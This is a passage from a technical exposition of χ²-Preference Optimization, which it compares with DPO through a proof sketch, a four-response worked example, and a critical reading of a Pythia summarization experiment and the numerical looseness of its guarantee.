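$$\mathcal{L}_{\chi\text{PO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\mathrm{clip}\big[\beta\phi(z_w) - \beta\phi(z_l)\big]\big)\Big].$$

The subscripts mark the winning and losing responses, as before. Clipping keeps the difference in the interval $[-2R_{\max}, 2R_{\max}]$, where $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible true reward.

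The two link functions turn the same learned reward into very different policies. Suppose $\beta = 0.1$, the fitted reward of one response exceeds that of another by 1, and the second response is as likely under the learned policy as under the reference policy. DPO then makes the first response 22,026 times as likely as it was under the reference policy, while χPO makes it 8.8 times as likely.

### Why a KL term stays in the mixture

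The χ² part supplies the caution, but the KL part is still useful. With a pure χ² penalty, a response's probability can fall to exactly zero, and it then no longer reflects how bad the response was.

Suppose two responses each have reference probability one half, and $\beta = 0.25$. Under the pure χ² penalty, a reward gap of 0.5 is enough to make the optimal policy always choose the better response. The DPO-style loss depends on recovering the gap from the policy, which is impossible here because gaps of 1 and 3 produce the same policy. With the KL term included, the slope of the penalty goes to minus infinity as $z$ approaches zero, so every response keeps some probability. The worse response then gets about 26% at a gap of 0.5 and about 9% at a gap of 1, and different gaps always produce different policies.

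Huang and colleagues prove the same guarantee, up to a small constant, for $\phi_\gamma(z) = z + \gamma\log z$ with any $0 < \gamma \le 1$, so the weight on the KL term can be tiny. They add that the choice of $\gamma$ may matter in practice in ways the theorem does not cover, because it also affects how large the implicit rewards get and whether the model class contains the target policy.

The two-stage method keeps its reward model separate from the policy, so it doesn't need the KL term. Huang and colleagues analyze a version without it that trains against $\hat r$ with a χ² penalty and replaces the ratio $\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}$ with $\pi/(\pi_{\text{ref}} + \eta\pi)$, a smoothed form that never exceeds $1/\eta$. Its guarantee resembles χPO's but adds a term for how far the reinforcement learning algorithm stops from the optimum of its objective.

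### The cap on the probability ratio

The mixed penalty also limits how much likelier any response can become. Ratios average to 1 under the reference policy, so every prompt has some response with a ratio of at most 1. Suppose true rewards run from 0 to $R_{\max}$. The link values of any two responses can then differ by at most $R_{\max}/\beta$, and since $\phi(1) = 1$, the largest ratio satisfies $z + \log z \le 1 + R_{\max}/\beta$. Its logarithm is not negative, so

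$$z \le 1 + \frac{R_{\max}}{\beta}.$$

The same reasoning for reverse KL gives only $z \le e^{R_{\max}/\beta}$. With $R_{\max} = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the cap is 11 for χ² and 22,026 for reverse KL. At $\beta = 0.05$, the caps are 21 and about 485 million.

These caps apply to whole responses. In a 100-token response, a ratio of 11 lets each token become about 2.4% likelier on average, and a ratio of 22,026 lets each become about 10.5% likelier. A policy that obeys the χPO cap at $\beta = 0.1$ can therefore make the tokens of a long answer only slightly likelier on average, although it can still shift probability between large groups of answers. The coverage coefficient averages these ratios, so for the best policy under the mixed penalty it is also at most $1 + R_{\max}/\beta$, no matter how rare the responses the reward favors are.

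### The theorem

The theorem assumes that the reference policy independently generated both responses in each of the $n$ comparisons, and that the labels follow the Bradley-Terry model with a hidden reward $r^*$ between 0 and $R_{\max}$. χPO returns the exact minimizer $\hat\pi$ of its loss over a policy class $\Pi$. Huang and colleagues also make two assumptions about $\Pi$.

The first assumption is realizability, which requires the policy class to contain the policy that is optimal for $r^*$ under the mixed penalty. That policy changes with $\beta$, so a class that meets the assumption at one penalty strength may fail it at another. A developer who tries several strengths must therefore assume that the class contains the optimal policy for each one.

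The second assumption concerns the size of implicit rewards. For every policy in $\Pi$ and every two responses $a$ and $b$ to the same prompt,

$$\big|\beta\phi(z_a) - \beta\phi(z_b)\big| \le V_{\max}.$$

For a network with no restriction on its outputs, $V_{\max}$ could be very large. If each token in a 100-token response becomes 10% more likely, the response's probability ratio is about 13,800. At $\beta = 0.05$, this gives an implicit reward of about 690, even if true rewards differ by no more than 1. Huang and colleagues point out that developers can measure and control $V_{\max}$, but acknowledge that restricting a policy class this way may be impractical because it requires checking pairs of responses for each policy.

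Under these assumptions, with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the draw of the data, the following holds for every comparator policy $\pi_{\text{cp}}$ at once:

$$J(\pi_{\text{cp}}) - J(\hat\pi) \;\lesssim\; V_{\max}e^{2R_{\max}}\sqrt{\frac{C(\pi_{\text{cp}})\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}} \;+\; \beta\, C(\pi_{\text{cp}}) \;+\; \frac{V_{\max}^2 e^{4R_{\max}}\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{\beta\, n}.$$

The first term reflects the error in the comparator's estimated reward. The second is bias, the price of a penalty that discourages the policy from moving even toward good responses. The third is the damage that overoptimization can still do, and it grows as $\beta$ shrinks. No term contains the coverage of any policy except the comparator. If a developer picks $\beta$ to balance the last two terms for one chosen comparator, the bound simplifies to

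$$J(\pi_{\text{cp}}) - J(\hat\pi) \;\lesssim\; V_{\max}e^{2R_{\max}}\sqrt{\frac{C(\pi_{\text{cp}})\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}}.$$

### The proof

Call $\hat r = \beta\phi(\hat\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ the implicit reward of the learned policy. Minimizing the χPO loss amounts to fitting $\hat r$ to the labelers' choices by maximum likelihood, so standard results on maximum likelihood apply. Take two responses from the reference policy and compare the gap that $\hat r$ puts between them, clipped as in the loss, with the true gap. With high probability, the mean square $\varepsilon^2$ of the difference satisfies

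$$\varepsilon^2 \;\lesssim\; R_{\max}^2e^{4R_{\max}}\,\frac{\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}.$$

The exponential comes from the flat ends of the Bradley-Terry curve. Increasing the reward gap from 0 to 0.1 raises the win probability from 50% to 52.5%, but increasing the gap from 5 to 5.1 raises the probability only from 99.33% to 99.39%. Choices between very unequal responses therefore carry little information about how unequal they are. Huang and colleagues note that every earlier analysis of this kind has the same exponential.

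By the Cauchy-Schwarz argument, the average error under any other policy $\pi$ is then at most $\sqrt{C(\pi)}\,\varepsilon$, up to a factor of about $V_{\max}/R_{\max}$ from the clipping. Stopping here would give an all-policy guarantee, because nothing yet bounds $C(\hat\pi)$.

The third step is a fact about penalties and has nothing to do with data. Define the penalized score of a policy under the learned reward as

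$$\hat J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[\hat r] - \beta D(\pi), \qquad D(\pi) = \tfrac12\big(C(\pi)-1\big) + \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

Under its own implicit reward, $\hat\pi$ has the highest penalized score of all policies. The implicit reward is by definition the derivative of the penalty at $\hat\pi$, so a small shift in probability changes the expected reward and the penalty by the same amount to first order. Since the objective is concave, $\hat\pi$ is therefore a maximum. The same argument applies to any policy under its own implicit reward, including one trained on no comparisons.

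Since $\hat J(\hat\pi) \ge \hat J(\pi_{\text{cp}})$, the shortfall splits into two parts:

$$J(\pi_{\text{cp}}) - J(\hat\pi) \;\le\; \big[J(\pi_{\text{cp}}) - \hat J(\pi_{\text{cp}})\big] + \big[\hat J(\hat\pi) - J(\hat\pi)\big].$$

The bandit proof for pessimism had the same structure, with a low estimate of each arm in place of the penalized score. The proof measures all rewards relative to the reference policy's average, because comparisons don't fix the zero point. The first bracket says how far the score underrates the comparator, which is at most $\sqrt{C(\pi_{\text{cp}})}\,\varepsilon + \beta D(\pi_{\text{cp}})$. The second says how far the score overrates the learned policy. Leaving out the clipping factor and a small leftover multiple of $\beta$, it is at most

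$$\sqrt{C(\hat\pi)}\;\varepsilon - \frac{\beta}{2}\,C(\hat\pi) \;\le\; \frac{\varepsilon^2}{2\beta}.$$

This inequality is the key step in the proof. The possible error grows with the square root of $C(\hat\pi)$, while the penalty grows with $C(\hat\pi)$, so the penalty exceeds the error once $C(\hat\pi)$ is large enough. The error minus the penalty is largest where $\sqrt{C(\hat\pi)} = \varepsilon/\beta$, and this maximum does not depend on the coverage coefficient.

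Reverse KL cannot replace the χ² penalty here. The earlier policy, which moves a tenth of its probability onto a one-in-a-million response, might have an error of $100\varepsilon$, but the KL penalty subtracts only $1.06\beta$. Canceling the error would therefore require $\beta$ to be about 94 times $\varepsilon$, and this multiple grows as the response gets rarer.

One line of the published proof wrongly bounds the comparator's KL divergence by half its χ² divergence. The bound fails for a policy that always gives a single response whose probability under the reference policy is one half, since its KL divergence is 0.69 and half its χ² divergence is 0.5. Huang and colleagues state the correct inequality, which has an extra factor of 2, elsewhere in the paper. Using it changes only a constant in the theorem.

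Only the first step needs the exact minimizer of the loss. The others apply to any checkpoint of a training run, with that checkpoint's error $\varepsilon$ in place of the statistical bound. A half-trained χPO policy therefore has a guarantee too, but the theorem does not bound its $\varepsilon$.

The second assumption already gives the class limited all-policy coverage, because if all implicit rewards are at most $V_{\max}$ apart, every policy in $\Pi$ has a ratio of at most roughly $V_{\max}/\beta$. A sceptic could object that this assumes the conclusion. Huang and colleagues answer that the best policy under the mixed penalty obeys such a cap anyway, so one can discard every policy that breaks it without losing the target. This doesn't work for DPO, whose target policy may have ratios as large as $e^{R_{\max}/\beta}$. Deriving the guarantee from all-policy coverage also gives a weaker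 result than the theorem. With the best choice of $\beta$, the shortfall shrinks like $n^{-1/3}$, so halving it takes eight times the data, compared with four times at the theorem's $n^{-1/2}$ rate.

### How far the argument extends

Other researchers have reused the technique. *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* (2026) proves a single-policy guarantee for a method that learns from ratings as well as comparisons, with a penalty that again mixes χ² and KL. *SquareχPO* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) keeps χPO's link function but replaces the logarithmic loss with the squared difference between the predicted win probability and the label. The logarithmic loss on one comparison is unbounded, so a few wrong labels can badly distort training, while the squared loss never exceeds 1. The paper proves single-policy guarantees that hold even when some labels are corrupted.

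*Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits* (2025) shows that, when policies are judged by the penalized objective, the amount of data a learner needs does not depend on coverage if the curvature of $f$ stays above a fixed positive level, as it does for χ². The learner also needs no separate pessimism mechanism. Reverse KL fails the condition because the curvature of $z\log z$ is $1/z$, which approaches zero as the ratio $z$ grows. Huang and colleagues instead compare policies by true reward alone, so they must also count the bias term $\beta\,C(\pi_{\text{cp}})$, which depends on coverage.

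χPO's guarantee depends on the Bradley-Terry assumption that a hidden reward explains people's preferences. Real preferences can be circular, with people preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, and then no hidden reward explains them. The natural goal in that case is a policy that no rival beats more than half the time. Huang and colleagues construct two such problems in which the data covers the goal policy well, with no ratio above 2. They show that however many comparisons an algorithm gets, on at least one of the problems some rival beats its policy at least 53% of the time on average. A repeated version of χPO still has a guarantee for circular preferences, but it is weaker and requires the data to cover a good reply to every policy.

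### Four responses and one hundred comparisons

Huang and colleagues illustrate the difference between χPO and DPO with a single prompt and four possible responses. In the table, $n$ is the number of comparisons, and the last two columns give the only two reward functions the learner considers.

| Response | Reference probability | At $n = 100$ | Reward $r_1$ (true) | Reward $r_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
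| $a_0$ | $1/2$ | 0.50 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| $a_1$ | $1/(2n)$ | 0.005 | 1 | 0 |
| $a_2$ | $1/(2n)$ | 0.005 | 0 | 1 |
| $a_3$ | $(n-2)/(2n)$ | 0.49 | 0 | 0 |

The two functions differ only on the rare responses $a_1$ and $a_2$. One hundred comparisons contain 200 responses, and the chance that none of them is rare is $0.99^{200}$, or about 13%. When that happens, both functions fit the data equally well. The example assumes that the learner then chooses $r_2$, the wrong one.

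No method could be expected to find $a_1$ from such data, but the data covers $a_0$ well, with a coverage coefficient of 2. Each policy should therefore be judged by how far it falls short of the 0.5 earned by always answering $a_0$. The reference policy falls short by 0.245. Both methods start from the same wrong reward and differ only in the policy they build from it.

| Penalty $\beta$ | DPO: share of $a_0$ | DPO: share of $a_2$ | DPO: shortfall | χPO: share of $a_0$ | χPO: share of $a_2$ | χPO: shortfall |
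|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.72 | 0.02 | 0.138 | 0.62 | 0.01 | 0.186 |
| 0.22 | 0.83 | 0.08 | 0.082 | 0.76 | 0.02 | 0.118 |
| 0.1 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.299 | 0.93 | 0.03 | 0.033 |
| 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.93 | 0.463 | 0.96 | 0.04 | 0.022 |
| 0.03 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.500 | 0.92 | 0.08 | 0.041 |

At $\beta = 0.1$, DPO outputs the worthless $a_2$ 60% of the time and falls short by 0.30, which is worse than not training. χPO outputs $a_2$ only 3% of the time and falls short by 0.03. DPO also lowers the probability of every response in the data, from 0.50 to 0.40 for $a_0$ and from 0.49 to 0.003 for $a_3$. Huang and colleagues connect this to a pattern several groups have seen in real DPO runs, where the probabilities of preferred and rejected responses both fall.

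The factor-of-nine gap at a single value of $\beta$ exaggerates the difference, since $\beta$ means something different in each method. With each at its best setting, DPO falls short by 0.08 (at $\beta$ near 0.22) and χPO by 0.02 (at $\beta$ near 0.07), a factor of four. In the table, χPO does worse than DPO above a $\beta$ of about 0.18, for example at $\beta = 0.5$, because its stronger penalty holds it too close to the reference policy.

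The example also allows a check on the proof, because the reward error is known exactly ($\varepsilon^2 = 0.02$). At $\beta = 0.1$ the coverage coefficient is 1.9 for χPO's policy and 71 for DPO's. With these values and each method's own penalty, the proof's inequalities bound the shortfall by 0.42 for χPO and 1.19 for DPO, while the true values are 0.03 and 0.30. The bounds rank the methods correctly, but χPO's is more than ten times too high and DPO's is vacuous. None of that slack comes from limited data, because $\varepsilon$ is exact.

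### What the example depends on

The loss in the example depends on how the learner breaks the tie. Huang and colleagues assume an adversary who always picks the wrong reward function. This is the right assumption for a worst-case theorem, because any fixed tie-breaking rule would choose incorrectly on one of the two possible problems. If a coin flip broke the tie instead, DPO at $\beta = 0.1$ would do slightly better on average than χPO. DPO would earn either 0.20 or 0.80, with an average of 0.50, and χPO would earn 0.47 or 0.50, with an average of 0.48.

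In the four-response problem, pessimism protects against a bad draw but does not improve the mean. An unseen response is as likely to be the good one as the bad one, so there is no bias toward overrated responses to correct. In the bandit with thirty neglected arms, pessimism also improved the mean, because picking the arm with the highest average favored overrated arms. Which of these cases a language model resembles is an empirical question.

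Huang and colleagues also state that DPO improves with data far more slowly than χPO, at a rate of $1/\log n$ rather than $1/\sqrt n$. In the one-prompt example, χPO's relative advantage does grow with more data. At $n = 10{,}000$, with each method at its best $\beta$, DPO falls short by 0.0098 and χPO by 0.0003, a ratio of about 30, up from four. But DPO's shortfall in this example shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$, so the example cannot establish the slower rate.

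The proof of the slower rate adds a second prompt, on which $a_0$ earns a small reward of $\log 2/(2\log n)$, about 0.075 at $n = 100$, and everything else earns nothing. DPO needs a small $\beta$ to favor $a_0$ enough to collect this reward, but a small $\beta$ makes it overoptimize on the first prompt. DPO falls short by at least 1/16 if $\beta$ is at or below $1/(2\log n)$, and by at least $\log 2/(16\log n)$ if $\beta$ is larger. Going from 100 comparisons to a million cuts the second bound only from 0.0094 to 0.0031, while a shortfall proportional to $1/\sqrt n$ would fall a hundredfold. The result also covers DPO with an added fine-tuning loss.

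The proof shows that for every dataset size there is some problem on which DPO does this badly with constant probability, whatever its $\beta$, and on which χPO with a suitable $\beta$ does much better. The problem changes with $n$ because the rare responses have probability $1/(2n)$, so these rates do not describe how a learner improves on a fixed problem as it gets more data. If $a_1$ and $a_2$ each had a fixed probability of 0.005, 10,000 comparisons would contain each of them about 100 times, and the learner would almost certainly find the right reward function.

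### Choosing the penalty strength

Finding the best $\beta$ values in the example requires the true reward, which a real developer doesn't know. Huang and colleagues give two ways to set $\beta$ for their theorem. Tuning it to one comparator gives the factor $\sqrt{C(\pi_{\text{cp}})}$, but requires knowing that comparator's coverage. Setting it in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$ doesn't require knowing the coverage, and the bound holds for all comparators at once, but the factor becomes $C(\pi_{\text{cp}})$. For a comparator with a coverage coefficient of 100, this bound is ten times larger than the tuned one.

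They also prove that, when the policy class comes from a class of reward models, a single $\beta$ achieves the better factor for every comparator simultaneously. They note in a footnote that it is unclear how to find this $\beta$ from data, because it depends on the true reward and coverage of every policy.

In the four-response example, when the rare responses are missing, no rule that looks only at the comparisons can tell whether $r_1$ or $r_2$ is true. But the best $\beta$ depends on which is true. If the learner has settled on $r_2$ and $r_2$ is true, the best policy always answers $a_2$, and $\beta$ should be as close to zero as possible. If $r_1$ is true, χPO should use about 0.07 and DPO about 0.22. Setting $\beta$ too low hurts χPO less than DPO. χPO's shortfall is at most 0.041 for every $\beta$ from 0.03 to 0.1, while DPO's is at least 0.30 throughout that range.

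The theorem's formula for $\beta$ does not remove the need to tune it. The formula sets $\beta$ in proportion to $\sqrt{V_{\max}^2 e^{4R_{\max}}\log(|\Pi|/\delta)/n}$, which is about 2.8 for the example, with $R_{\max} = 1$, $V_{\max} = 2$ and a 5% chance of failure. At $\beta = 2.8$, χPO hardly moves from the reference policy, and its shortfall is 0.23, ten times its shortfall at $\beta = 0.07$.

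## χ²-Preference Optimization on summarization: the test and the bound in numbers

Huang and colleagues also trained language models with χPO and DPO, in what they call preliminary evaluations. χPO did much better than DPO when training ran long or the penalty was weak, but the two methods tied at the setting the paper treats as standard for DPO. The theorem doesn't explain either result, because with realistic numbers its bound is far above the largest possible error.

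### The experiment

Huang and colleagues trained on 92,900 comparisons from TL;DR, the collection of Reddit posts and compared summaries that Stiennon and colleagues built. Their reference policy was a Pythia model with 1 billion parameters, already fine-tuned to write summaries. Both methods used the same learning rate, the same optimizer and batches of 64 comparisons, so an epoch takes about 1,450 steps.

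They consider one epoch at $\beta = 0.05$ the usual setup for DPO. To provoke overoptimization, they also trained for two and four epochs and tried $\beta = 0.005$. Each final model summarized 512 posts, and GPT-4o chose between its summary and the one in the fine-tuning dataset, shown in random order. The table gives the average win rate over three training seeds, with its standard error.

| Penalty $\beta$ | Epochs | DPO win rate (%) | χPO win rate (%) | χPO's lead (points) |
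|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 55.8 ± 2.1 | 56.5 ± 1.3 | 0.7 |
| 0.05 | 2 | 50.3 ± 0.8 | 56.1 ± 0.6 | 5.8 |
| 0.05 | 4 | 38.0 ± 0.7 | 48.0 ± 1.6 | 10.0 |
| 0.005 | 1 | 14.7 ± 3.9 | 50.6 ± 1.6 | 35.9 |
| 0.005 | 2 | 3.4 ± 1.5 | 52.8 ± 2.3 | 49.4 |
| 0.005 | 4 | 0.5 ± 0.2 | 51.6 ± 0.8 | 51.1 |

χPO has the higher average in every row. In the first row the difference is 0.7 points, with a standard error of about 2.5, so it is indistinguishable from zero. The gaps of 5.8 and 10.0 points after two and four epochs are more than five times their standard errors. At $\beta = 0.005$ DPO collapsed, and after four epochs it won about 3 comparisons in 512.

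χPO also got worse with too much training. At $\beta = 0.05$ its win rate fell from 56.1% after two epochs to 48.0% after four. DPO lost more, but an algorithm with a guarantee against overoptimization still lost 8 points. At $\beta = 0.005$ its win rate stayed between 50% and 53%, so it avoided DPO's collapse but never reached the 56% it had at the larger $\beta$. Huang and colleagues describe χPO as robust over two orders of magnitude of $\beta$, although the two values in their results differ by one.

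At their best settings, χPO's win rate is 56.5% and DPO's is 55.8%. The experiment therefore supports the claim that χPO is less sensitive to bad settings, but it doesn't show that χPO produces better summaries than a DPO run stopped in time. Huang and colleagues also measured win rates every 250 steps over two epochs. DPO peaked at around half an epoch, with high variance between seeds, and then declined, while χPO improved smoothly and leveled off during the second epoch. Scoring only the last checkpoint therefore penalizes DPO for training past its peak.

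The results also lack a win rate for the reference policy. A win rate of 48% or 51% could be above or below the reference policy's, so the results can't show whether χPO avoided falling far below that policy, as guaranteed.

Memorization may also explain the late decline. A model that sees the same 92,900 comparisons four times can memorize individual labels, including mistaken ones, which would hurt it even on responses that the data covers well. A penalty on distance from the reference policy limits that damage only indirectly. Accuracy on the dataset's 83,800 held-out comparisons would help distinguish memorization from drift.

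### The penalty in the code

The theorem's link function is $\phi(z) = z + \log z$, where $z$ is the probability ratio of a whole response. Huang and colleagues found that these ratios could make training unstable, so they used a more general form:

$$\tilde\phi(z) = \exp\!\big(\mathrm{clip}_{[-88,\,20]}(\alpha\log z)\big) + \gamma\log z .$$

The probability of a summary is the product of its token probabilities, so $\log z$ is the sum over tokens of the learned log probability minus the reference log probability. The code multiplies that sum by $\alpha$, clips it, and takes the exponential. Na and colleagues computed their χ² penalty token by token, so χPO's whole-response ratio is closer to the quantity in the theorems.

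The clipping mostly prevents numerical trouble. The lower limit keeps the exponential from underflowing, since $e^{-88}$ is near the smallest number that 32-bit arithmetic represents at full precision. The upper limit matters only when the exponential term reaches $e^{20}$, or about 485 million. Huang and colleagues justify this limit with the theoretical cap on the ratio, $1 + R_{\max}/\beta$, but that cap is only 21 at $\beta = 0.05$ and $R_{\max} = 1$, far below 485 million. At $\alpha = 1$, a 50-token summary passes the upper limit if its tokens become about 49% likelier on average. Beyond the limit, the χ² part of the link stops growing, and only the logarithm, which is DPO's link, still changes with the ratio.

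The theorem uses a different clip, applied to the difference between two implicit rewards. This clip requires a value for $R_{\max}$, which nobody knows for human judgments, and Huang and colleagues don't list one among their settings.

The hyperparameter search for χPO also covered $\alpha \in \{1/4, 1\}$ and $\gamma \in \{0.1, 1\}$. Only $\alpha = 1$ corresponds to the χ² penalty. The chosen values are reported as 1.25 and 2.00, which match $1 + \alpha$, the order of the divergence. If that is what they represent, five of the six χPO results use $\alpha = 1/4$, a penalty stronger than KL but weaker than χ², and only the two-epoch run at $\beta = 0.05$ uses $\alpha = 1$. The practical reason to choose $\alpha = 1/4$ is that a link that grows like $z^{1/4}$ is easier to optimize when $z$ can be huge. But the theorem's proof relies on the link growing in proportion to $z$.

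The guarantee gets weaker with this change. Huang and colleagues note that their method of proof extends to these divergences at slightly worse rates, without writing out the analysis. The main step is to replace the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality with Hölder's inequality. For $\alpha = 1/4$, with $e$ the reward error and $\varepsilon$ its root-mean-square value under the reference policy,

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi|e| \;\le\; \Big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[z^{5/4}\big]\Big)^{4/5}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}|e|^5\Big)^{1/5}.$$

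If errors never exceed some fixed size, the last factor is at most a constant times $\varepsilon^{2/5}$. Subtracting a penalty of $\beta$ times $\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[z^{5/4}]$ leaves at most a constant times $\varepsilon^2/\beta^4$, compared with $\varepsilon^2/\beta$ in the χ² proof. Since $\varepsilon^2$ shrinks like $1/n$ and the bias grows with $\beta$, the best choice of $\beta$ bounds the shortfall at order $n^{-1/5}$. Halving this bound takes 32 times as much data, compared with four times at the theorem's rate.

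The search also favors χPO, which had four combinations of $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ to choose from at each $\beta$, while DPO had no extra parameter to tune. If the four were equally good and the search picked the one with the highest win rate, that win rate would be too high by about one standard error on average. In the first row, where the methods are closest, that is 1.3 points, nearly twice the gap between them. It is too little to explain the larger gaps in the other rows.

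### The same β in two formulas

The more serious problem is that $\beta$ means different things in the two methods. Huang and colleagues compare them at equal $\beta$ and report that χPO ends with a much lower KL divergence from the reference policy. They take this as evidence that the χ² penalty is both stronger and better at preventing overoptimization. But a stronger KL penalty would also lower the KL divergence, and in Gao and colleagues' experiments, strengthening the KL penalty had the same effect on gold reward as stopping early. We can't tell from the data whether χPO did better because its penalty has a better shape or only because its penalty is stronger.

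The link functions show how large the difference in strength is. Suppose the fitted rewards of two responses differ by $g$, and the worse one is as likely as it was under the reference policy. At χPO's optimum, the better response has the ratio $z$ that solves

$$z^{\alpha} + \gamma\log z = 1 + \frac{g}{\beta}.$$

DPO's solution is $\log z = g/\beta$. For each setting in the experiment, the table below gives the $\beta$ at which DPO would raise the better response by the same amount as χPO does.

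| χPO setting | DPO's equivalent $\beta$ at $g = 0.1$ | At $g = 1$ | At $g = 3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\beta = 0.05$, 1 epoch ($\alpha = 1/4$, $\gamma = 1$) | 0.065 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| $\beta = 0.05$, 2 epochs ($\alpha = 1$, $\gamma = 1$) | 0.13 | 0.35 | 0.74 |
| $\beta = 0.05$, 4 epochs ($\alpha = 1/4$, $\gamma = 0.1$) | 0.026 | 0.084 | 0.18 |
| $\beta = 0.005$, all runs ($\alpha = 1/4$, $\gamma = 0.1$) | 0.008 | 0.047 | 0.12 |

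Each row increases from left to right. χPO's penalty tightens as the fitted reward gap grows, which is the shape the theory supports, whereas a larger $\beta$ in DPO would tighten the penalty by the same factor at every gap.

The table also shows that, at a gap of 1, χPO's penalty is stronger than DPO's for the same $\beta$. χPO with $\beta = 0.05$ behaves like DPO with a $\beta$ between 0.08 and 0.35, and χPO with $\beta = 0.005$ behaves like DPO with a $\beta$ of 0.047. By this measure, DPO's penalty was nine times weaker than χPO's in the comparison where DPO collapsed at $\beta = 0.005$.

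DPO at $\beta = 0.05$ might be a fairer match for χPO at $\beta = 0.005$. In that comparison, DPO leads after one epoch (55.8% to 50.6%), but χPO leads after two (52.8% to 50.3%) and four (51.6% to 38.0%). The four-epoch result hints that the regularizer's shape matters, but the pairing assumes a gap of 1. With a gap of 3, the match would be DPO at 0.12, which the experiment doesn't include. The pairing also assumes that both methods reach their optimum, and real runs stop well short of it.

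The link is also asymmetric, which the table doesn't show. With $\alpha = 1/4$ and $\gamma = 0.1$, making a preferred response 10 nats more likely raises its link value by 12.2, while making a rejected response 10 nats less likely lowers its link value by only 1.9. Under DPO both changes count as 10. χPO's training signal therefore favors raising preferred responses over suppressing rejected ones, once the two have moved apart. This asymmetry could help avoid DPO's pattern of lowering the probability of both, and it has little to do with the strength of the penalty.

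To separate strength from shape, an experimenter would have to tune $\beta$ for DPO at least as thoroughly as Huang and colleagues tuned $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ for χPO. Judging by the table, a reasonable range for $\beta$ is about 0.05 to 0.75. If DPO kept a win rate near 56% through four epochs at some $\beta$ in that range, strength would be enough to explain the results. If χPO had a higher win rate than DPO at every matched KL divergence, shape would be the better explanation. Tuning could matter, because the runs with a loose constraint peaked earliest in Rafailov and colleagues' 2024 experiments.

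### The bound in numbers

With $\beta$ tuned to one comparator, the theorem's bound is $V_{\max}e^{2R_{\max}}\sqrt{C(\pi_{\text{cp}})\log(|\Pi|/\delta)/n}$, up to a constant. The bound is smallest when the comparator is the reference policy, which has $C = 1$. The smallest range of implicit rewards that Huang and colleagues show to be attainable in general is $V_{\max} = 2R_{\max}$. Leaving out the constant and $\delta$ makes the bound smaller still.

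With $R_{\max} = 1$, $V_{\max} = 2$ and $n = 100{,}000$, the factor in front of the square root is 14.8 (218 when squared). The bound drops below 1, the largest possible shortfall, only if $\log|\Pi|$ is under about 458. With the 92,900 comparisons used in the experiment, the limit on $\log|\Pi|$ is about 425. Training for four epochs doesn't raise it, because $n$ counts distinct comparisons.

A $\log|\Pi|$ of 425 corresponds to 614 bits, enough to specify about 38 network weights at 16 bits each, while Pythia has a billion weights. For infinite policy classes, theorists replace the number of policies with the number that differ noticeably from one another. Zhou and colleagues note that for linear models the logarithm of that number is roughly the number of parameters. Applying this rule to Pythia gives $\log|\Pi| \approx 10^9$ and a bound of about 1,500. Getting the bound below 1 would take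 218 billion comparisons.

Fine-tuning may explore only a small part of what a network can represent, in which case counting parameters overstates the class. But the class would have to shrink by a factor of more than two million to reach 425. The calculation also assumes a reward range that is too narrow. With $R_{\max} = 1$, the best possible summary beats the worst only 73% of the time. If GPT-4o's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, DPO's 0.5% win rate at $\beta = 0.005$ requires a reward gap of at least 5.3 on some prompts.

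| $R_{\max}$ | $V_{\max}$ | $\log\lvert\Pi\rvert$ | Bound at $n = 92{,}900$ | Largest possible shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 425 | 1.0 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | $10^9$ | 1,530 | 1 |
| 5 | 10 | 0.69 (two policies) | 602 | 5 |
| 5 | 10 | $10^9$ | 23 million | 5 |

At $R_{\max} = 5$ the bound is vacuous even for a class of two policies. Bringing it down to 5 would take about 1.3 billion comparisons. Each additional unit of reward range multiplies the number of comparisons needed by $e^4$, or about 55, before counting the growth in $V_{\max}$.

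Restoring the constant makes the bound even looser. Huang and colleagues give the constant in their appendix as $64 + 4\gamma$, which is 68 for the version in the main theorem. With $R_{\max} = 1$ and a 5% chance of failure, a class of two policies would then need 3.7 million comparisons.

These figures assume that the developer sets $\beta$ to suit the bound. The theorem also has a three-term form that holds for any $\beta$, including those in the experiment. With $R_{\max} = 1$, $V_{\max} = 2$ and the constants left out, that form stays below 1 only if $\log|\Pi|$ is under 16 at $\beta = 0.05$ and under 2 (about seven policies) at $\beta = 0.005$. The bound gets much looser as $\beta$ shrinks, but χPO's measured win rate after four epochs was higher at the smaller $\beta$, at 51.6% against 48.0%. This doesn't contradict the bound, which is too loose here to rule out any result.

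Even a tight bound would not apply directly to these win rates. The theorem requires the reference policy to have generated the compared summaries, but Stiennon and colleagues collected them years before the Pythia models existed. The theorem also concerns responses sampled from the learned policy, but GPT-4o judged summaries produced by greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token. Because a greedy policy always gives the same response to a prompt, its coverage coefficient is very large. For a 30-token summary whose tokens each have a reference probability of one half, it is about a billion.

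### What the rate is for

A defender of the theorem can reply that it was never meant to forecast win rates. Huang and colleagues present the χ² penalty as "a general principle to guide algorithm design" and don't calculate the bound for their experiment. On this view, the useful part is the form of the bound, which depends on coverage only through the comparator and shrinks as $1/\sqrt n$.

Three points support the reply. Earlier analyses of other methods share the exponential in $R_{\max}$, so it is little help in judging which method is better. Huang and colleagues believe the bound is the best possible in general for multi-armed bandits, so much of its size may come from how bad the worst case really is. Their proof that DPO can do badly uses rewards between 0 and 1 and a class of only two reward functions, so the separation between the methods does not depend on large constants.

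The reply is reasonable, but if the theorem's value lies in its design advice, experiments have to show that the advice works, and this one shows it only at a shared $\beta$. A rate also describes what happens as data grows. Huang and colleagues varied $\beta$ and the number of epochs but trained on a single dataset size, so their results can't show whether χPO gains on DPO as $n$ increases. Training both methods on, say, 10,000, 30,000 and 92,900 comparisons, with $\beta$ tuned at each size, would test the rate directly.

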